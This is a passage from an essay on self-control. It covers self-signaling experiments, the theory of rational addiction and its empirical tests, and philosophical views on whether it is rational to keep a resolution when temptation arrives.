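where w measures how much she cares about what her choice reveals. Her "gut" knows her true disposition and influences her choice, but she can learn about it only by seeing what she does.

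An action can reveal a lot about a person even when little is at stake. Prelec and Bodner point out that someone who takes a dollar from a collection plate when nobody is looking is as much a thief as someone who takes all the money. This helps explain why a dieter might care about one biscuit that will have no visible effect on her weight.

Their main example is Tom, who is tempted by a casual sexual encounter but doesn't want to be the kind of man who enjoys such encounters. His temptation is the sum of his lasting inclination and the chemistry on this occasion, which he can't tell apart. Each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose the encounter has other drawbacks that amount to 0.5, so that if Tom didn't care about his self-image, he would give in whenever his temptation was above 0.5. If w = 1 and Tom wants his inclination to be as low as possible, his behaviour depends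 on how he interprets his own choices.

| | Gives in if temptation exceeds | Chance of abstaining | Inclination inferred if he abstains | Inclination inferred if he gives in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes his choice at face value | 0.88 | 39% | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Allows for his wish to look good | 0.84 | 35% | 0.28 | 0.62 |

If Tom takes his choice at face value, he ignores that he abstained partly to feel good about himself. He thinks his temptation must have been below 0.5, when it could have been as high as 0.88. On average he estimates his inclination at 0.40, although the true average is 0.50, so he flatters himself without having to suppress any unwelcome fact.

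If a person takes into account that he is abstaining to prove something to himself, abstaining is less impressive, and on average his opinion of himself doesn't improve. He still abstains nearly as often, because giving in would now be worse news about himself. Prelec and Bodner compare this to compulsive washing, where someone can't prove he is clean by washing but would confirm that he is dirty if he didn't. People who discount their good behaviour in this way also have to behave even better to prove anything, which pushes them towards rules with words like "always" and "never". Quattrone and Tversky made a similar point about Calvinists, according to a 1993 release from Stanford University News Service. A Calvinist can't earn salvation by good works, but may take a single sin as evidence that he is not among the chosen.

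The model also explains why people make resolutions so easily. A man who resolves on Monday to behave well on Saturday enjoys the good news immediately, while the sacrifice is still far off. By Saturday the sacrifice counts in full, so he may change his mind. Any discounting of the outcome, even exponential, can produce this pattern.

The wish for good news about oneself doesn't always support self-control. Prelec and Bodner describe a man who would benefit from joining a dating service but hates what joining would imply about him, so he needs willpower to join despite the signal. They also admit that their model leaves out the struggle of resisting temptation, since in it someone who cares enough about the signal just does the right thing.

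### Ice water, gifts and bracelets

*Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984) reports the classic experiment on self-signaling. In it, 38 students kept a forearm in cold water, then exercised and did it again. Between the two trials, some were told that people likely to live long tolerate the cold better after exercise, and others were told that they tolerate it worse. The students' tolerance changed in whichever direction suggested a long life, though enduring the cold could not make them live longer.

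Most denied trying to influence the result. The popular website Exploring Your Mind reports that 29 of the 38 denied it, and that 60 percent of those 29 believed their hearts were healthy. Another site, Dinamicas Grupales, reports that only about 20 percent of the nine who admitted it believed the same. This looks like the difference between Tom's two ways of interpreting his choice, but the 20 percent represents only about two people.

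Later work supports the basic effect. In *Effort denial in self-deception*, women changed their pain tolerance to get good news about their future skin quality, but their reports of how hard they tried implied the opposite. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, argue that people can deceive themselves this way only when the situation is vague enough for them to see a choice as something that just happened to them. The effect may not carry over to most resolutions, because whether someone smoked a cigarette is much less vague than a pain threshold.

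The results on giving are mixed. Prelec and Bodner cite an experiment by Bodner in which people pledged money they might not have to pay. Those who thought they weren't generous enough pledged relatively more when they were unlikely to have to pay, as if to raise their self-esteem without giving much. But *Actions and the Self* notes substantial evidence that people also use uncertainty as an excuse to be selfish. When Zachary Grossman (2015) varied the chance that a gift would go through, he found more support for the idea that people want to look good to others than for self-signaling.

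In 2012, Ayelet Gneezy, Uri Gneezy and colleagues reported field experiments in which fewer people bought a product when they could name their own price than when the price was fixed and low. They concluded that people would rather buy nothing than feel cheap. The experiments are evidence that self-image affects what people buy, but the customers weren't trying to resist a temptation.

If people behave well to protect their later self-image, they should behave better when they expect to remember what they did. The most direct test of this is the pair of experiments in *Bracelets of pride and guilt* (2020), in which some participants were paid to wear bracelets that reminded them of how they had behaved earlier. The bracelets seemed to make people expect to remember, but there was no sign of self-signaling. Participants seemed to justify their behaviour to themselves instead. Bénabou and Tirole's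 model allows for excuses, but if people can always find one this easily, self-reputation can't do much to restrain them.

None of these studies looked at willpower. Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge that no study had directly tested whether people follow personal rules because of self-reputation. The closest evidence they found is a version of Kirby and Guastello's experiment with money, in which students had first preferred a smaller immediate payment to a larger one six days later. After learning only that they would freely make the same choice four more times, 33 percent switched. When the experimenters also suggested that choices tend to repeat, 46 percent switched, but the increase was not statistically significant. When the first choice was binding, 84 percent switched. Some people may therefore link their choices without prompting, although some of the 33 percent might have switched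 if they had just been asked again.

### A fixed trait or a shared expectation?

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a lapse shows a person how strong her will already was. In Ainslie's account, personal rules resemble unwritten treaties between successive selves. A lapse changes what those selves expect of one another, so the rule can collapse even if the person learns nothing new about her character. The two accounts are close because Ainslie also says that people are unsure what they will do, but that is different from being unsure how strong their will is.

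Bénabou and Tirole's version avoids two problems with the simple model of relapse. It works even though the woman knows which period will be the last. And if she remembers a lapse, she can't undo it by declaring a fresh start, because she now knows she is weak-willed. But the version works only if the strength of her will is fixed and she keeps forgetting how strong it is.

A long record of success is less useful for distinguishing the theories than one might expect. Suppose a fixed trait, strength of will, is all that matters. If twenty years of sobriety showed that someone's will was strong, one drink should do little harm. But if weak-willed people would also have stayed sober to protect their confidence, those years are not evidence of a strong will, and one drink could still be devastating.

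Two thought experiments distinguish the theories better. In the first, which is Ainslie's, the smoker's future smoking is already settled. In the second, she learns exactly how strong her will is, but her future smoking is still open.

| If she resists because of | Future smoking already settled | Strength of will already known |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure in what her choice reveals about her willpower | Still resists | Loses her reason to resist |
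| Self-reputation (Bénabou and Tirole) | Loses her reason to resist | Loses her reason to resist |
| Later selves' expectations (Ainslie) | Loses her reason to resist | Can still resist |

Ainslie's account differs from Bénabou and Tirole's in the second case. Someone who knows her own β can still fear that one cigarette will lead to many. The woman in the simple model of relapse knew her β was 0.5 and still had this fear.

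An experiment could approximate this by giving half the participants a willpower score that they believed was accurate. In each half, some people would face a temptation once, and others would know it was going to recur. If recurrence made people more patient only when they had no score, that would favour Bénabou and Tirole. If it increased patience equally in both halves, that would favour Ainslie. It would be hard to get participants to trust a test score more than their own next choice.

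## Is addiction a rational plan or a failed bargain?

A smoker who quits and relapses several times seems to have successive selves that want different things. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) argue that even strong addictions are usually rational, meaning that the addict is time-consistent and has chosen her pattern of use with its consequences in mind. If they are right, her successive selves have no conflict to resolve by bargaining.

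### Addiction as a plan

In Becker and Murphy's model, each cigarette adds to a stock of past use, which declines at a steady rate. In a harmful addiction, a larger stock lowers the smoker's wellbeing, so she gets less satisfaction from the same number of cigarettes, but it also increases how much she gains from one more. She foresees both effects, so when she decides whether to smoke, she counts both the price of a cigarette and the harm it will do to her later wellbeing and earnings.

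Becker and Murphy call someone potentially addicted if using more now would lead her to use more later. This happens when

(σ + 2d) × M > N,

where σ is her discount rate, d is the rate at which the stock wears off, M is how much the stock adds to the appeal of further use, and N is how quickly the harm from extra stock grows. Impatient people are therefore more prone to harmful addictions, but a patient person can also become addicted if M is large enough.

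A strong addiction makes moderate use unstable. In a made-up example, an impatient smoker has a stock S of past smoking, half of which wears off each year, so she has to smoke S/2 a year to keep it constant. Her best plan is to smoke 0.8 × S − 3, or nothing if that is negative. When the stock is 10, both amounts are 5, so she could smoke 5 a year forever. But if the stock is 11, she smokes 5.8 and it rises to 11.3. After seven years it is above 16 and she smokes about 10 a year. If it starts at 9, she smokes 4.2 and it falls to 8.7. After seven years she has stopped.

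In a fuller version of Becker and Murphy's model, heavy use eventually levels off, so people tend to smoke a lot or not at all. A temporary shock can push someone over the threshold into heavy use. Becker and Murphy give the example of soldiers who became addicted under the stress of Vietnam. Most quit after coming home, but some had built up a large enough stock of past use to stay addicted.

The model also explains why people quit strong addictions abruptly. Past smoking adds most to the appeal of a cigarette for someone who will go on smoking, so a person who has decided to stop has little reason to taper off and accepts severe discomfort now for a larger gain later. Becker and Murphy interpret failed attempts as a search for a less painful method. They compare a smoker who says she wants to quit but can't to a single person who says he wants to marry but can't. Each will act once the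 long-term benefits sufficiently outweigh the short-term drawbacks. They accept that many addicts are unhappy, but argue that these people often started because they were unhappy and would be even worse off without the drug.

### Do smokers respond to future prices?

If smokers plan ahead, they should smoke less as soon as they learn that cigarettes will cost more next year, because they expect to cut down then and want a weaker habit by that time. Smokers who ignore the future would wait until the price rises to cut down.

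In *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994) tested the theory of rational addiction with cigarette sales in American states from 1955 to 1985. Sales were lower when the next year's price was higher, as the theory predicts. The long-run response to a price change was almost twice the short-run response, which also fits the theory, because the stock of past consumption takes time to adjust.

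But the same method can indicate addiction where there is none. Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied it to milk, eggs and oranges, and all three seemed to be rationally addictive. Their simulations showed that the method tends to give this result when consumption changes slowly from year to year, or when it affects prices even slightly. They concluded that researchers often can't use this kind of data to distinguish rational addiction from consumption that merely changes slowly.

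In *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously*, the Norwegian economist Ole Røgeberg (2004) argued more broadly that economists had accepted a theory with wildly inaccurate assumptions, defended those assumptions with stories invented for the purpose, and then used the theory to judge what was good for addicts. In a letter that Gelman (2009) published as *Ole Rogeberg writes*, Røgeberg mocked the idea that people inject more and more heroin because they have worked out that this is the best path for their "addiction stocks".

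Røgeberg and Melberg (2011), in *Acceptance of unsupported claims about reality*, surveyed researchers who had published on rational addiction theory. The answers suggested that these researchers were better at evaluating pure theory and statistical predictions than claims about causes or welfare. This difference matters because a model can predict cigarette sales well without describing how smokers decide. Yet Røgeberg (2020) explains in *Addiction Classics* that if addicts really are carrying out their best plans, addiction needs no more attention from government than any other consumer choice. Røgeberg also calls the theory unfalsifiable. That seems too strong for its prediction about prices but fair for its account of failed quitting, since almost any failure could be part of a search for a better method.

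### A better test and a second explanation

In *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001), Gruber and Köszegi found further problems with the 1994 test. The test assumed that smokers could foresee prices a year ahead, but of 160 state tax changes between 1973 and 1996, only eight became law that early. It also measured sales rather than consumption, and people stock up before a price rise. When California announced a tax increase in November 1988, sales rose from 6.7 packs per person that month to 8.7 in December, then fell to around 6. When Gruber and Köszegi allowed each state to have its own trend, the main result changed sign.

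They therefore looked at the months between a tax becoming law and taking effect, using birth certificates, which recorded how much about four million mothers a year smoked. An announced tax that would raise the price by 10 percent reduced mothers' smoking by about 2 percent before they had to pay it. This is better evidence that smokers look ahead, although pregnant women have unusual reasons to think about quitting.

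Someone can look ahead and still be time-inconsistent, however. Suppose a woman would gain 4 by smoking this month. If she also smokes next month, this month's smoking will cost her 4.5 later. If she quits next month, it will cost her 6, because smoking now makes quitting harder. If she is time-consistent, she stops now in either case. If β = 0.8, the costs feel like 3.6 and 4.8, so she smokes if she expects to continue and stops now if she expects a tax to make her quit next month. She responds to the expected tax just as a time-consistent smoker with costs of 3.6 and 4.8 would. But without the tax, she smokes this month, which her earlier selves would have wanted to prevent.

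Gruber and Köszegi could not tell from their data whether smokers are time-consistent or present-biased, but the two justify very different taxes. A tax should cover only the harm smokers do to others if they are time-consistent, but also some of the harm they do to themselves if they are present-biased. Gruber and Köszegi estimated this harm to themselves at $30.45 per pack, counting only the value of the years of life lost. With a monthly β of 0.9, a smoker ignores a tenth of this, or about $3. The best tax is lower, because a sophisticated smoker already smokes less to restrain her later selves. They calculated a tax between $0.33 and $2.89 per pack, depending on how habit-forming cigarettes are and how quickly the stock of past smoking wears off. The speed at which smokers adjusted to past taxes ruled out the lowest figures, leaving a minimum of roughly $1.

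The exact figure depends on a disputed value of life and on judging smokers by their long-run preferences. But the case for some tax doesn't depend on choosing between selves. Gruber and Köszegi prove that, in their model, a small tax benefits every self. Each self loses almost nothing by smoking slightly less than it would choose, and gains more because later selves also smoke less. In *A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads*, they add that poorer smokers respond more to prices and so benefit more, which makes cigarette taxes less of a burden on the poor than economists had thought.

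### Are smokers happier when cigarettes cost more?

*Anti smoking policies and smoker well being* (2015) explains that economists have turned to smokers' wellbeing because time-consistent and present-biased smokers can respond to prices in the same way. A price rise should make a time-consistent smoker worse off, since she could already have smoked less at the old price, but it may make a present-biased smoker better off.

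Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan (2005) compared cigarette taxes with surveys of happiness in the United States and Canada. They used characteristics such as age and education to estimate how likely each person was to smoke, because comparing actual smokers would have left out people the tax had persuaded to quit. In both countries, higher taxes made likely smokers happier relative to other people.

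This finding is hard to reconcile with rational addiction, but the evidence is indirect, since people likely to smoke also live with other smokers and may benefit when their families smoke less. It also doesn't show that present bias is why smokers need help, because a tax could also benefit people who smoke because they have lost confidence in their resolutions.

### Relapse as bankruptcy

*Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction* (Ainslie, 2013) describes addiction as a temporary preference for an inferior reward, combined with a repeated failure to forestall it. Nearly everyone has such preferences, but addicts differ in that their resistance has collapsed.

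In the simple model of relapse, a woman abstained because she feared that one lapse would lead to more. After several failed attempts, an addict may expect to relapse whatever she does today, so abstaining now no longer seems to make later abstinence more likely. Ainslie calls this a kind of bankruptcy, because the addict can no longer offer herself a deal she believes she will keep.

This also explains why an addict can respond to incentives without following a plan. Ainslie compares addiction to eczema, in which a person voluntarily scratches an involuntary itch. The addict weighs the advantages and disadvantages each time, so a higher price can change what she does. But if she hoped beforehand to choose differently, her choices are not a plan, even if each one made sense at the time.

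Ainslie thinks that policy-makers who rely on punishment are right that addicts respond to incentives, but underestimate how much punishment it takes to make up for addicts' lost belief that they will stay sober. He interprets Alcoholics Anonymous's advice to stay sober one day at a time as a way to restart the bargaining when addicts have little trust in themselves. An alcoholic who has broken many promises to quit forever may still believe a promise about today.

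Ainslie's account can explain sudden recoveries as well as sudden relapses, since a new reason for confidence can change what an addict expects of herself. Its weakness is that researchers have no good measure of this confidence apart from what she goes on to do. *Intertemporal Bargaining in Habit* (Ainslie, 2016) suggests another reason why addicts persist as the harm grows. A distant prospect such as good health motivates people only if they care about it when they imagine it now, and a drug's immediate rewards can crowd it out. An addict may predict the harm as accurately as anyone else but care less about it. Ainslie admits that controlled experiments probably can't separate this process from bargaining.

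### Mistakes and habits

In 2004 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed that much addictive use is a mistake. In their model, a person is usually in a "cold" state, in which she chooses sensibly and looks ahead. A cue, such as the sight of a bar, can put her into a "hot" state, in which she takes the drug even if she would prefer not to. Past use makes this more likely. She knows this can happen, so in the cold state she may avoid bars or enter rehabilitation.

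This model offers a different explanation for the veterans who recovered, which is that they had left most of their cues in Vietnam. It also has different implications for policy, because a tax makes a person in the hot state poorer without stopping her from using the drug. Limits on advertising might help more, as might requiring people to order the drug in advance.

The neuroscientists Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins emphasise habit instead. Researchers identify habits by changing the value of a reward. A rat learns to press a lever for sunflower seeds, and the experimenters later make it sick after it eats some. A rat with little training then stops pressing, but one with long training may continue even though it no longer wants the seeds. As Wang and Monterosso explain, Everitt and Robbins think that something similar happens in addiction, and that craving may be a story people tell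 themselves afterwards to explain what they did.

Wang and Monterosso doubt this. They ask readers to imagine that the shame of using heroin came as soon as the needle went in, but the high came a day later. The habit would surely be easier to break, which suggests that the timing of the reward matters. They still give habit a role. If someone has smoked after every meal for years, an empty plate makes her think of a cigarette before anything else, and she may not consider an alternative.

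Ainslie is also unconvinced by the habit explanation. In some experiments, people with addictions adjusted more slowly than others when the rewards changed, but those experiments involved small amounts of money, and people lose much more to addiction.

| Account | Why she smokes | Would she want cigarettes out of reach? | Does a fine deter her when she is tempted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational addiction | It is part of her best plan | No | Yes |
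| Present bias | She gives immediate pleasure extra weight | Yes, if sophisticated | Yes |
| Failed bargain | She doubts that abstaining today will help her abstain later | Yes | Yes, if large enough |
| Cue-triggered mistake | A cue overrides her judgement | Yes | No |
| Habit | A cue sets off a learned response | Yes, if she notices the habit | No |

### Failed attempts and the demand for limits

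According to figures that Gruber and Köszegi cite, 38 million of America's 46 million smokers had tried to quit by 1993. The average smoker tried every eight and a half months, and 54 percent of serious attempts failed within a week. Becker and Murphy suggest that smokers who fail are still searching for a painless way to quit. This could explain some of the failures, but Gruber and Köszegi find it implausible that people would learn so slowly.

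Teenagers' forecasts are harder for the theory to explain. Among American high school seniors who smoked, 56 percent said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31 percent of them had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74 percent of the ones who expected to stop were smoking five years later, compared with 72 percent of the ones who didn't expect to. Rational planners can make mistakes, but so many of them shouldn't err in the same direction. These teenagers resemble naive agents, although they may also have underestimated how addictive nicotine is.

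Some smokers also penalise themselves for smoking. Gruber and Köszegi describe a study in which people tore up a dollar bill for each cigarette above a daily limit. A rational addict might buy nicotine gum to make abstaining less unpleasant, but she has no reason to make smoking worse. The Philippine deposit contracts suggest that few smokers want such penalties, but that the penalties work for some who accept them. That evidence counts against the view that a tempted smoker can't respond to a fine. It doesn't rule out cue-triggered mistakes, because the threat of losing her deposit could make a smoker avoid cues while she is still calm.

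### Small payments for abstaining

In contingency management, patients receive a small reward soon after a test confirms that they have not used a drug. Stephen Higgins and colleagues (1994) gave 40 adults addicted to cocaine the same counselling, and also gave half of them vouchers for clean urine samples. In the voucher group, 75 percent completed the 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 40 percent of the others. The voucher group's longest periods of abstinence averaged 11.7 weeks, compared with 6.0 for the others. In 2019 Caitlin Notley and colleagues pooled about 30 trials with smokers and found that people offered rewards were about one and a half times as likely as the others to have quit at six months or later.

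The effect of these rewards suggests that cues and habits don't fully control addictive behaviour. But it doesn't refute rational addiction, because a payment for abstaining works like a higher price for the drug. A few dollars would be unlikely to achieve what the prospect of better health could not unless people discounted future health very steeply. Jennifer Lussier and colleagues (2006) found that vouchers had larger effects in trials that delivered them immediately. That also suggests steep discounting, but an exponential discounter with a high enough rate would prefer a prompt reward too. Ainslie's account might explain why some people stay abstinent after the payments end, since weeks of success give them a reason to trust themselves again. The trials did not measure whether this happened.

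### An experiment with phones

Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) tested several of these ideas together by tracking how much about 2,000 American adults used social media and other tempting apps on their phones. They paid a randomly chosen group to use the apps less for three weeks, and this group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. In the three weeks after the payments ended, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Past use therefore seems to increase present use, as it does in Becker and Murphy's model.

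Another randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for themselves. They were not paid to use their phones less, but their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. A time-consistent person would have no reason to restrict herself this way, though some people may have used the limits mainly as a reminder of how long they had spent. Allcott and colleagues used a model that allows for both habit and self-control problems, and estimated that self-control problems caused 31 percent of social media use.

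The experiment also included a test like the one with cigarette taxes, because people learned about the payments three weeks before they began. A rational addict would have started cutting back immediately, so that the habit would be weaker by the time she was paid to resist it. The participants cut back little in advance, and Allcott and colleagues concluded that they gave little thought to how habits form. People may plan their phone use less carefully because phones are much less dangerous than cigarettes. But even pregnant smokers, who did respond in advance, may have been trying to quit for the baby's sake rather than following a lifetime plan for smoking.

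## Is it rational to keep a resolution when temptation arrives?

A tax or a voucher gives a smoker a new reason to abstain, but a resolution changes neither the pleasure of the cigarette nor the harm it does. If she wants to smoke when the time comes, it is hard to see how her earlier decision could make it rational to refuse.

Suppose a woman decides on Friday afternoon to go to a party that evening and stop after two drinks, because she wants a clear head on Saturday. By ten o'clock she has had two, and a friend offers her another. She now thinks it would be better to keep drinking. She has learned nothing new, and she predicted in the afternoon that she would feel this way. The made-up numbers below show how much she values each possible evening at different times.

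| | Friday afternoon, and again on Saturday | Friday at ten |
|---|---|---|
| Goes and stops at two drinks | 10 | 9 |
| Stays at home | 6 | 6 |
| Goes and carries on drinking | 3 | 12 |

Decision theorists usually assume that a rational person acts on her evaluation at the moment of choice, so at ten she should carry on. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this in the afternoon and stays at home. Gold (2021) gets the same result with a packet of biscuits in *Guard against temptation* and calls it perverse, because all the successive selves would have preferred to start and then stop. Hinchman (2017) describes the underlying problem. An intention seems to make it rational to follow through even if the person would abandon it on reconsidering, yet what is rational for her when she acts should surely depend on how she sees things then.

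Ainslie and Monterosso suggest that "rational" could mean having consistent preferences or pursuing what one prefers from the greatest distance. By either standard, the woman should stop at two. But at ten she can still ask why she should care about either.

### A cause or only a sign?

Ainslie answers that more than one evening is at stake, because someone tempted at a party will treat tonight's choice as a forecast of what she will do at later parties. The philosopher Michael Bratman objected in "Planning and Temptation" that a choice can be evidence about later choices without affecting them. Palma (2000), in a review of *Faces of Intention*, quotes Bratman's demand that Ainslie show that today's abstinence is not only a sign of an underlying tendency "but also a cause of such future choices".

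Bratman compares abstaining for the sake of the evidence to taking one box in Newcomb's problem. In his lecture notes *Strength of Will* (2009), the philosopher Richard Holton describes a version in which a billionaire offers someone box A alone or both boxes A and B. Box B contains $1,000. Box A contains $1 million if the billionaire predicted last night that she would take only box A, and nothing if he predicted that she would take both. His predictions are right 99.9 percent of the time. If she treats her choice as evidence of what he predicted, box A alone is worth $999,000 on average and both boxes are worth $2,000. But the money is already in place, so whatever box A contains, she will get $1,000 more by taking both.

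Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational. Bratman's worry is that Ainslie's account works only for people who would take one box.

Suppose the woman at the party would gain 3 by carrying on tonight, and keeping her limit at later parties is worth 20 to her. She thinks she has an 80 percent chance of keeping it later if she stops tonight, but only a 50 percent chance if she doesn't. Judged as evidence of what she will do later, stopping is worth 30 percent of 20, or 6, so she should stop. But some of the gap may exist only because people who are less fond of drinking tend to stop both tonight and later. If that accounts for 20 of the 30 percentage points, stopping tonight improves her chances by only 10 points. Judged by its effects, stopping is then worth only 2, so she should carry on.

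### If nobody will remember the lapse

In *Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?*, Ainslie (2007) replies that in ordinary temptation, unlike in Newcomb's problem, the person is her own predictor. The box that may hold a fortune corresponds to the rewards she expects from resisting in future. A lapse tonight would make later ones more likely, so her choice affects what is in the box. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky presented Newcomb's problem to students in 1992, found that they tended to choose one box, and attributed this to magical thinking. Ainslie suspects instead that people are used to choices that both reveal and change what they will do.

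Dion Scott-Kakures, reviewing *Breakdown of Will*, wonders whether reasoning from one's past choices counts as deliberation. A woman who reasons that she stopped drinking last time, so she will stop this time, seems to be predicting her behaviour instead of deciding what to do. That would be a problem if her later selves merely copied earlier ones, but in Ainslie's account the prediction changes how much she stands to lose by drinking, and weighing that loss is part of deciding.

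We can test Ainslie's reply by supposing she knows that she will remember nothing of the evening after ten, and that nobody else will either. Her later selves will then have the same expectations whatever she does, so she can't gain the 10 points from setting an example. Her choice is still evidence of how fond she is of drinking, which accounts for the other 20 points. Someone who would take one box in Newcomb's problem should therefore still stop, since 20 percent of 20 is 4, but Ainslie's reply gives her no reason to stop.

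So Ainslie can answer Bratman when people remember their lapses, which they usually do. But a drinker who breaks her resolution to stop at two will have just as bad a hangover if she forgets the lapse, and many of us would think she still had good reason to stop. If so, the value of a precedent can't be the only thing that makes it rational to keep a resolution.

### Choosing the whole evening

In the philosopher Edward McClennen's alternative, resolute choice, a person adopts a plan and carries it out because it is her plan, without relying on precedents, penalties or locks. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains that she must be able to defend the plan both when she makes it and when she acts on it. She can defend it because planning saves resources that she values at both times. If the woman couldn't rely on her plan, she would have to stay at home or perhaps pay someone to collect her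 at ten. Even at ten, she prefers stopping at two, worth 9, to having stayed at home, worth 6.

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) defends a similar view with a story adapted from David Hume. A farmer needs a neighbour's help with his harvest next week, and the neighbour will need his help a week later. The farmer is about to retire to Florida and doesn't care about the neighbour, so once he has received help he will gain nothing by returning it. But the neighbour will help only if the farmer sincerely assures him that he will return the favour, and the farmer is a poor liar. If he thinks it will be rational to break his word, he can't give a sincere assurance, and both men harvest alone.

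Gauthier concludes that people should choose between whole courses of action. The farmer's best course is to give the assurance and keep it, because he can't sincerely give an assurance while choosing to break it. Gauthier's test is whether carrying out a plan still leaves a person better off than if he had never made it. The farmer's plan passes because he gains more from the neighbour's help than he loses by returning it, and the plan of the woman at the party passes because 9 is more than 6.

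The obvious objection is that by ten o'clock she is already at the party, so she can no longer choose to stay at home, and carrying on is worth 12. Gauthier replies that if she reasons this way, she can't make the plan in the first place. An objector he discusses accepts this, but says it shows only that it would be useful to believe one should keep such plans, not that the belief is true. It is hard to see how Gauthier can fully answer this, because the woman at ten has already had the benefit of her plan. Gold also asks why a person should judge her actions by how well her own life goes, instead of by what is best at the moment or for humanity.

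### What she will think on Saturday

Bratman accepts that a person's present evaluations normally settle what it is rational for her to do, and he calls putting a policy ahead of them "policy worship". In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman, 2005), he discusses a diner whose policy is to drink only one glass of wine so that she can work after dinner. Policies are useful only if they are fairly stable, so there is a presumption in favour of keeping them. Her present preference for a second glass would normally override this presumption, but she knows that she would later regret drinking it and be glad to have refused. Someone who makes plans normally identifies with how she will see things later, so this knowledge can stop her present preference from overriding the policy.

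By this test the woman at the party should stop at two, since she will regret it on Saturday if she doesn't. But Bratman and Gauthier disagree about a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire will pay someone $1 million if she intends tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin would make her ill for a day, and she will get the money before it is time to drink. Gauthier's test implies that she should drink it, because she would still be better off than if she had never formed the intention. Bratman's implies that she shouldn't, because she would not regret keeping the money and staying well. But if she knows this tonight, she can't intend to drink the toxin, so she doesn't get the money. Ainslie thinks she can form the intention only by staking the credibility of her other resolutions on carrying it out.

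Holton gives a case in which regret is no guide. Yuri is in love with both Tonia and Lara, and vows to commit himself to whichever he is with. It would be rational for him to choose one and stay with her. But if he is easily contented, he won't regret leaving either, and if he is easily discontented, he will have regrets whatever he does.

Bratman has another argument that doesn't depend on regret. The diner's wish for a second glass "just this once" guides only what she does now, while her policy helps organise her life over time. The policy therefore has a better claim to represent where she stands. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman, 2017) develops the idea of governing one's life over time. As Gold explains, Bratman doesn't think rationality requires everyone to have this aim, so the argument may not apply to someone who doesn't care about it.

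### Refusing to reconsider

Holton thinks people form resolutions specifically to resist inclinations they expect to have later. According to Gold's summary, he sees willpower as the effort of not reconsidering. When the friend offers a third drink, the woman says no without weighing the pleasure against the hangover. Her refusal is rational if it is reasonable for her to have a tendency not to reconsider in such situations. She doesn't have to believe at ten that stopping is better, because she doesn't reconsider whether to stop.

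If she does ask, Holton agrees that it would be rational to change her mind. His account therefore can't help her once she has started to wonder. Gold adds that she can infer merely from remembering the resolution that her judgement has probably shifted, since she made it because she expected that to happen. This objection seems less damaging. In the afternoon she predicted both that her judgement would shift and that the shift would pass, so noticing it gives her no new information about whether to drink.

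### One person as a team

Gold offers the woman a way to resist even after she has reconsidered. If she asks at ten "What should I do now?", the answer is to carry on. But she can instead think of herself as a member of a team made up of all her successive selves, and ask what the whole person should do and what her own part in it is. The best plan for the whole person is to stop at two, so she does. She acted as the team's director in the afternoon, when she worked out the plan and memorized it. At ten she only has to follow it, and remembering it may remind her that she is part of a longer life.

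Team reasoning differs from caring about one's other selves. Suppose a student has to study on at least eight of ten evenings to pass an exam. If tonight's self cares equally about all ten selves but expects three of the others to skip studying, she sees no point in studying, because she would only bring the total to seven. If every self expects this, none studies. A team reasoner works out the best plan for all ten evenings and does her part in it, unless she thinks too many of the others will fail to do theirs.

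Gold admits that this doesn't show the woman has to stop. If she identifies only with herself at ten o'clock, carrying on is an equally good way to get what she wants. A reason to identify with the whole person has to come from elsewhere. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, for example, argues that people need to see themselves as lasting over time because their projects do. Gold notes that our projects could also lead us to identify with a group. At the party, that group might be the friends who want another round.

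### Where the verdicts differ

All these views can support stopping in the original case. They lead to different conclusions if nobody will remember the evening, or if the party turns out to be so tedious for anyone sober that stopping at ten o'clock is then worth only 5 to her, less than staying at home would have been.

| View | Original party | Nobody will remember | Tedious party |
|---|---|---|---|
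| Precedent (Ainslie) | Stop, if it affects later parties enough | Carry on | Stop, if it affects later parties enough |
| Whole plan (McClennen, Gauthier) | Stop | Stop | Carry on |
| Expected regret (Bratman) | Stop | Carry on | Stop, if she would still regret drinking |
| Not reconsidering (Holton) | Stop, unless she reconsiders | Stop, unless she reconsiders | Stop, unless she reconsiders |
| Team reasoning (Gold) | Stop, if she identifies with the whole person | The same | The same, if stopping is still best for the whole person |

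Forgetting is a problem for Bratman's appeal to regret as well as for Ainslie, because she can't regret a lapse she doesn't know about. Bratman could still argue that the policy represents where she stands. The tedious party is awkward for McClennen and Gauthier, because on their view she is released from the plan even though she may still wish on Saturday that she had kept it.

### When is she just being stubborn?

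Suppose that at ten she gets a message cancelling all her Saturday plans. A clear head no longer matters much, and still refusing a third drink seems merely stubborn.

In his lecture notes, Holton criticizes anyone who lets the earlier ranking decide, comparing them to a machine locked into its plan. McClennen can reply that this person must also be able to defend the plan at the time of choice. Gauthier's test alone is too weak here, because stopping may still be better than having stayed at home. But Gauthier says in a footnote that people can reasonably change their minds when circumstances differ from what they expected.

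Bratman can answer the charge most easily. On his view, if a drinker won't regret the third drink, her present preference can override her limit. The charge is harder to answer if she would regret breaking any rule, however pointless. A miser may regret every small luxury, but that doesn't make his thrift reasonable.

On Ainslie's account, a cancelled Saturday is a fairly safe exception, because she can't arrange one whenever she wants a drink. But if she still fears setting a precedent, then on his account she has a reason to refuse, like the dieter with the harmless sandwich.

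In Holton's view, it is rational to reconsider a resolution in circumstances where a tendency to reconsider is reasonable, and an important change of plans is presumably one of them. In practice, though, someone who is good at not reconsidering may not notice that the reason for her resolution no longer holds.

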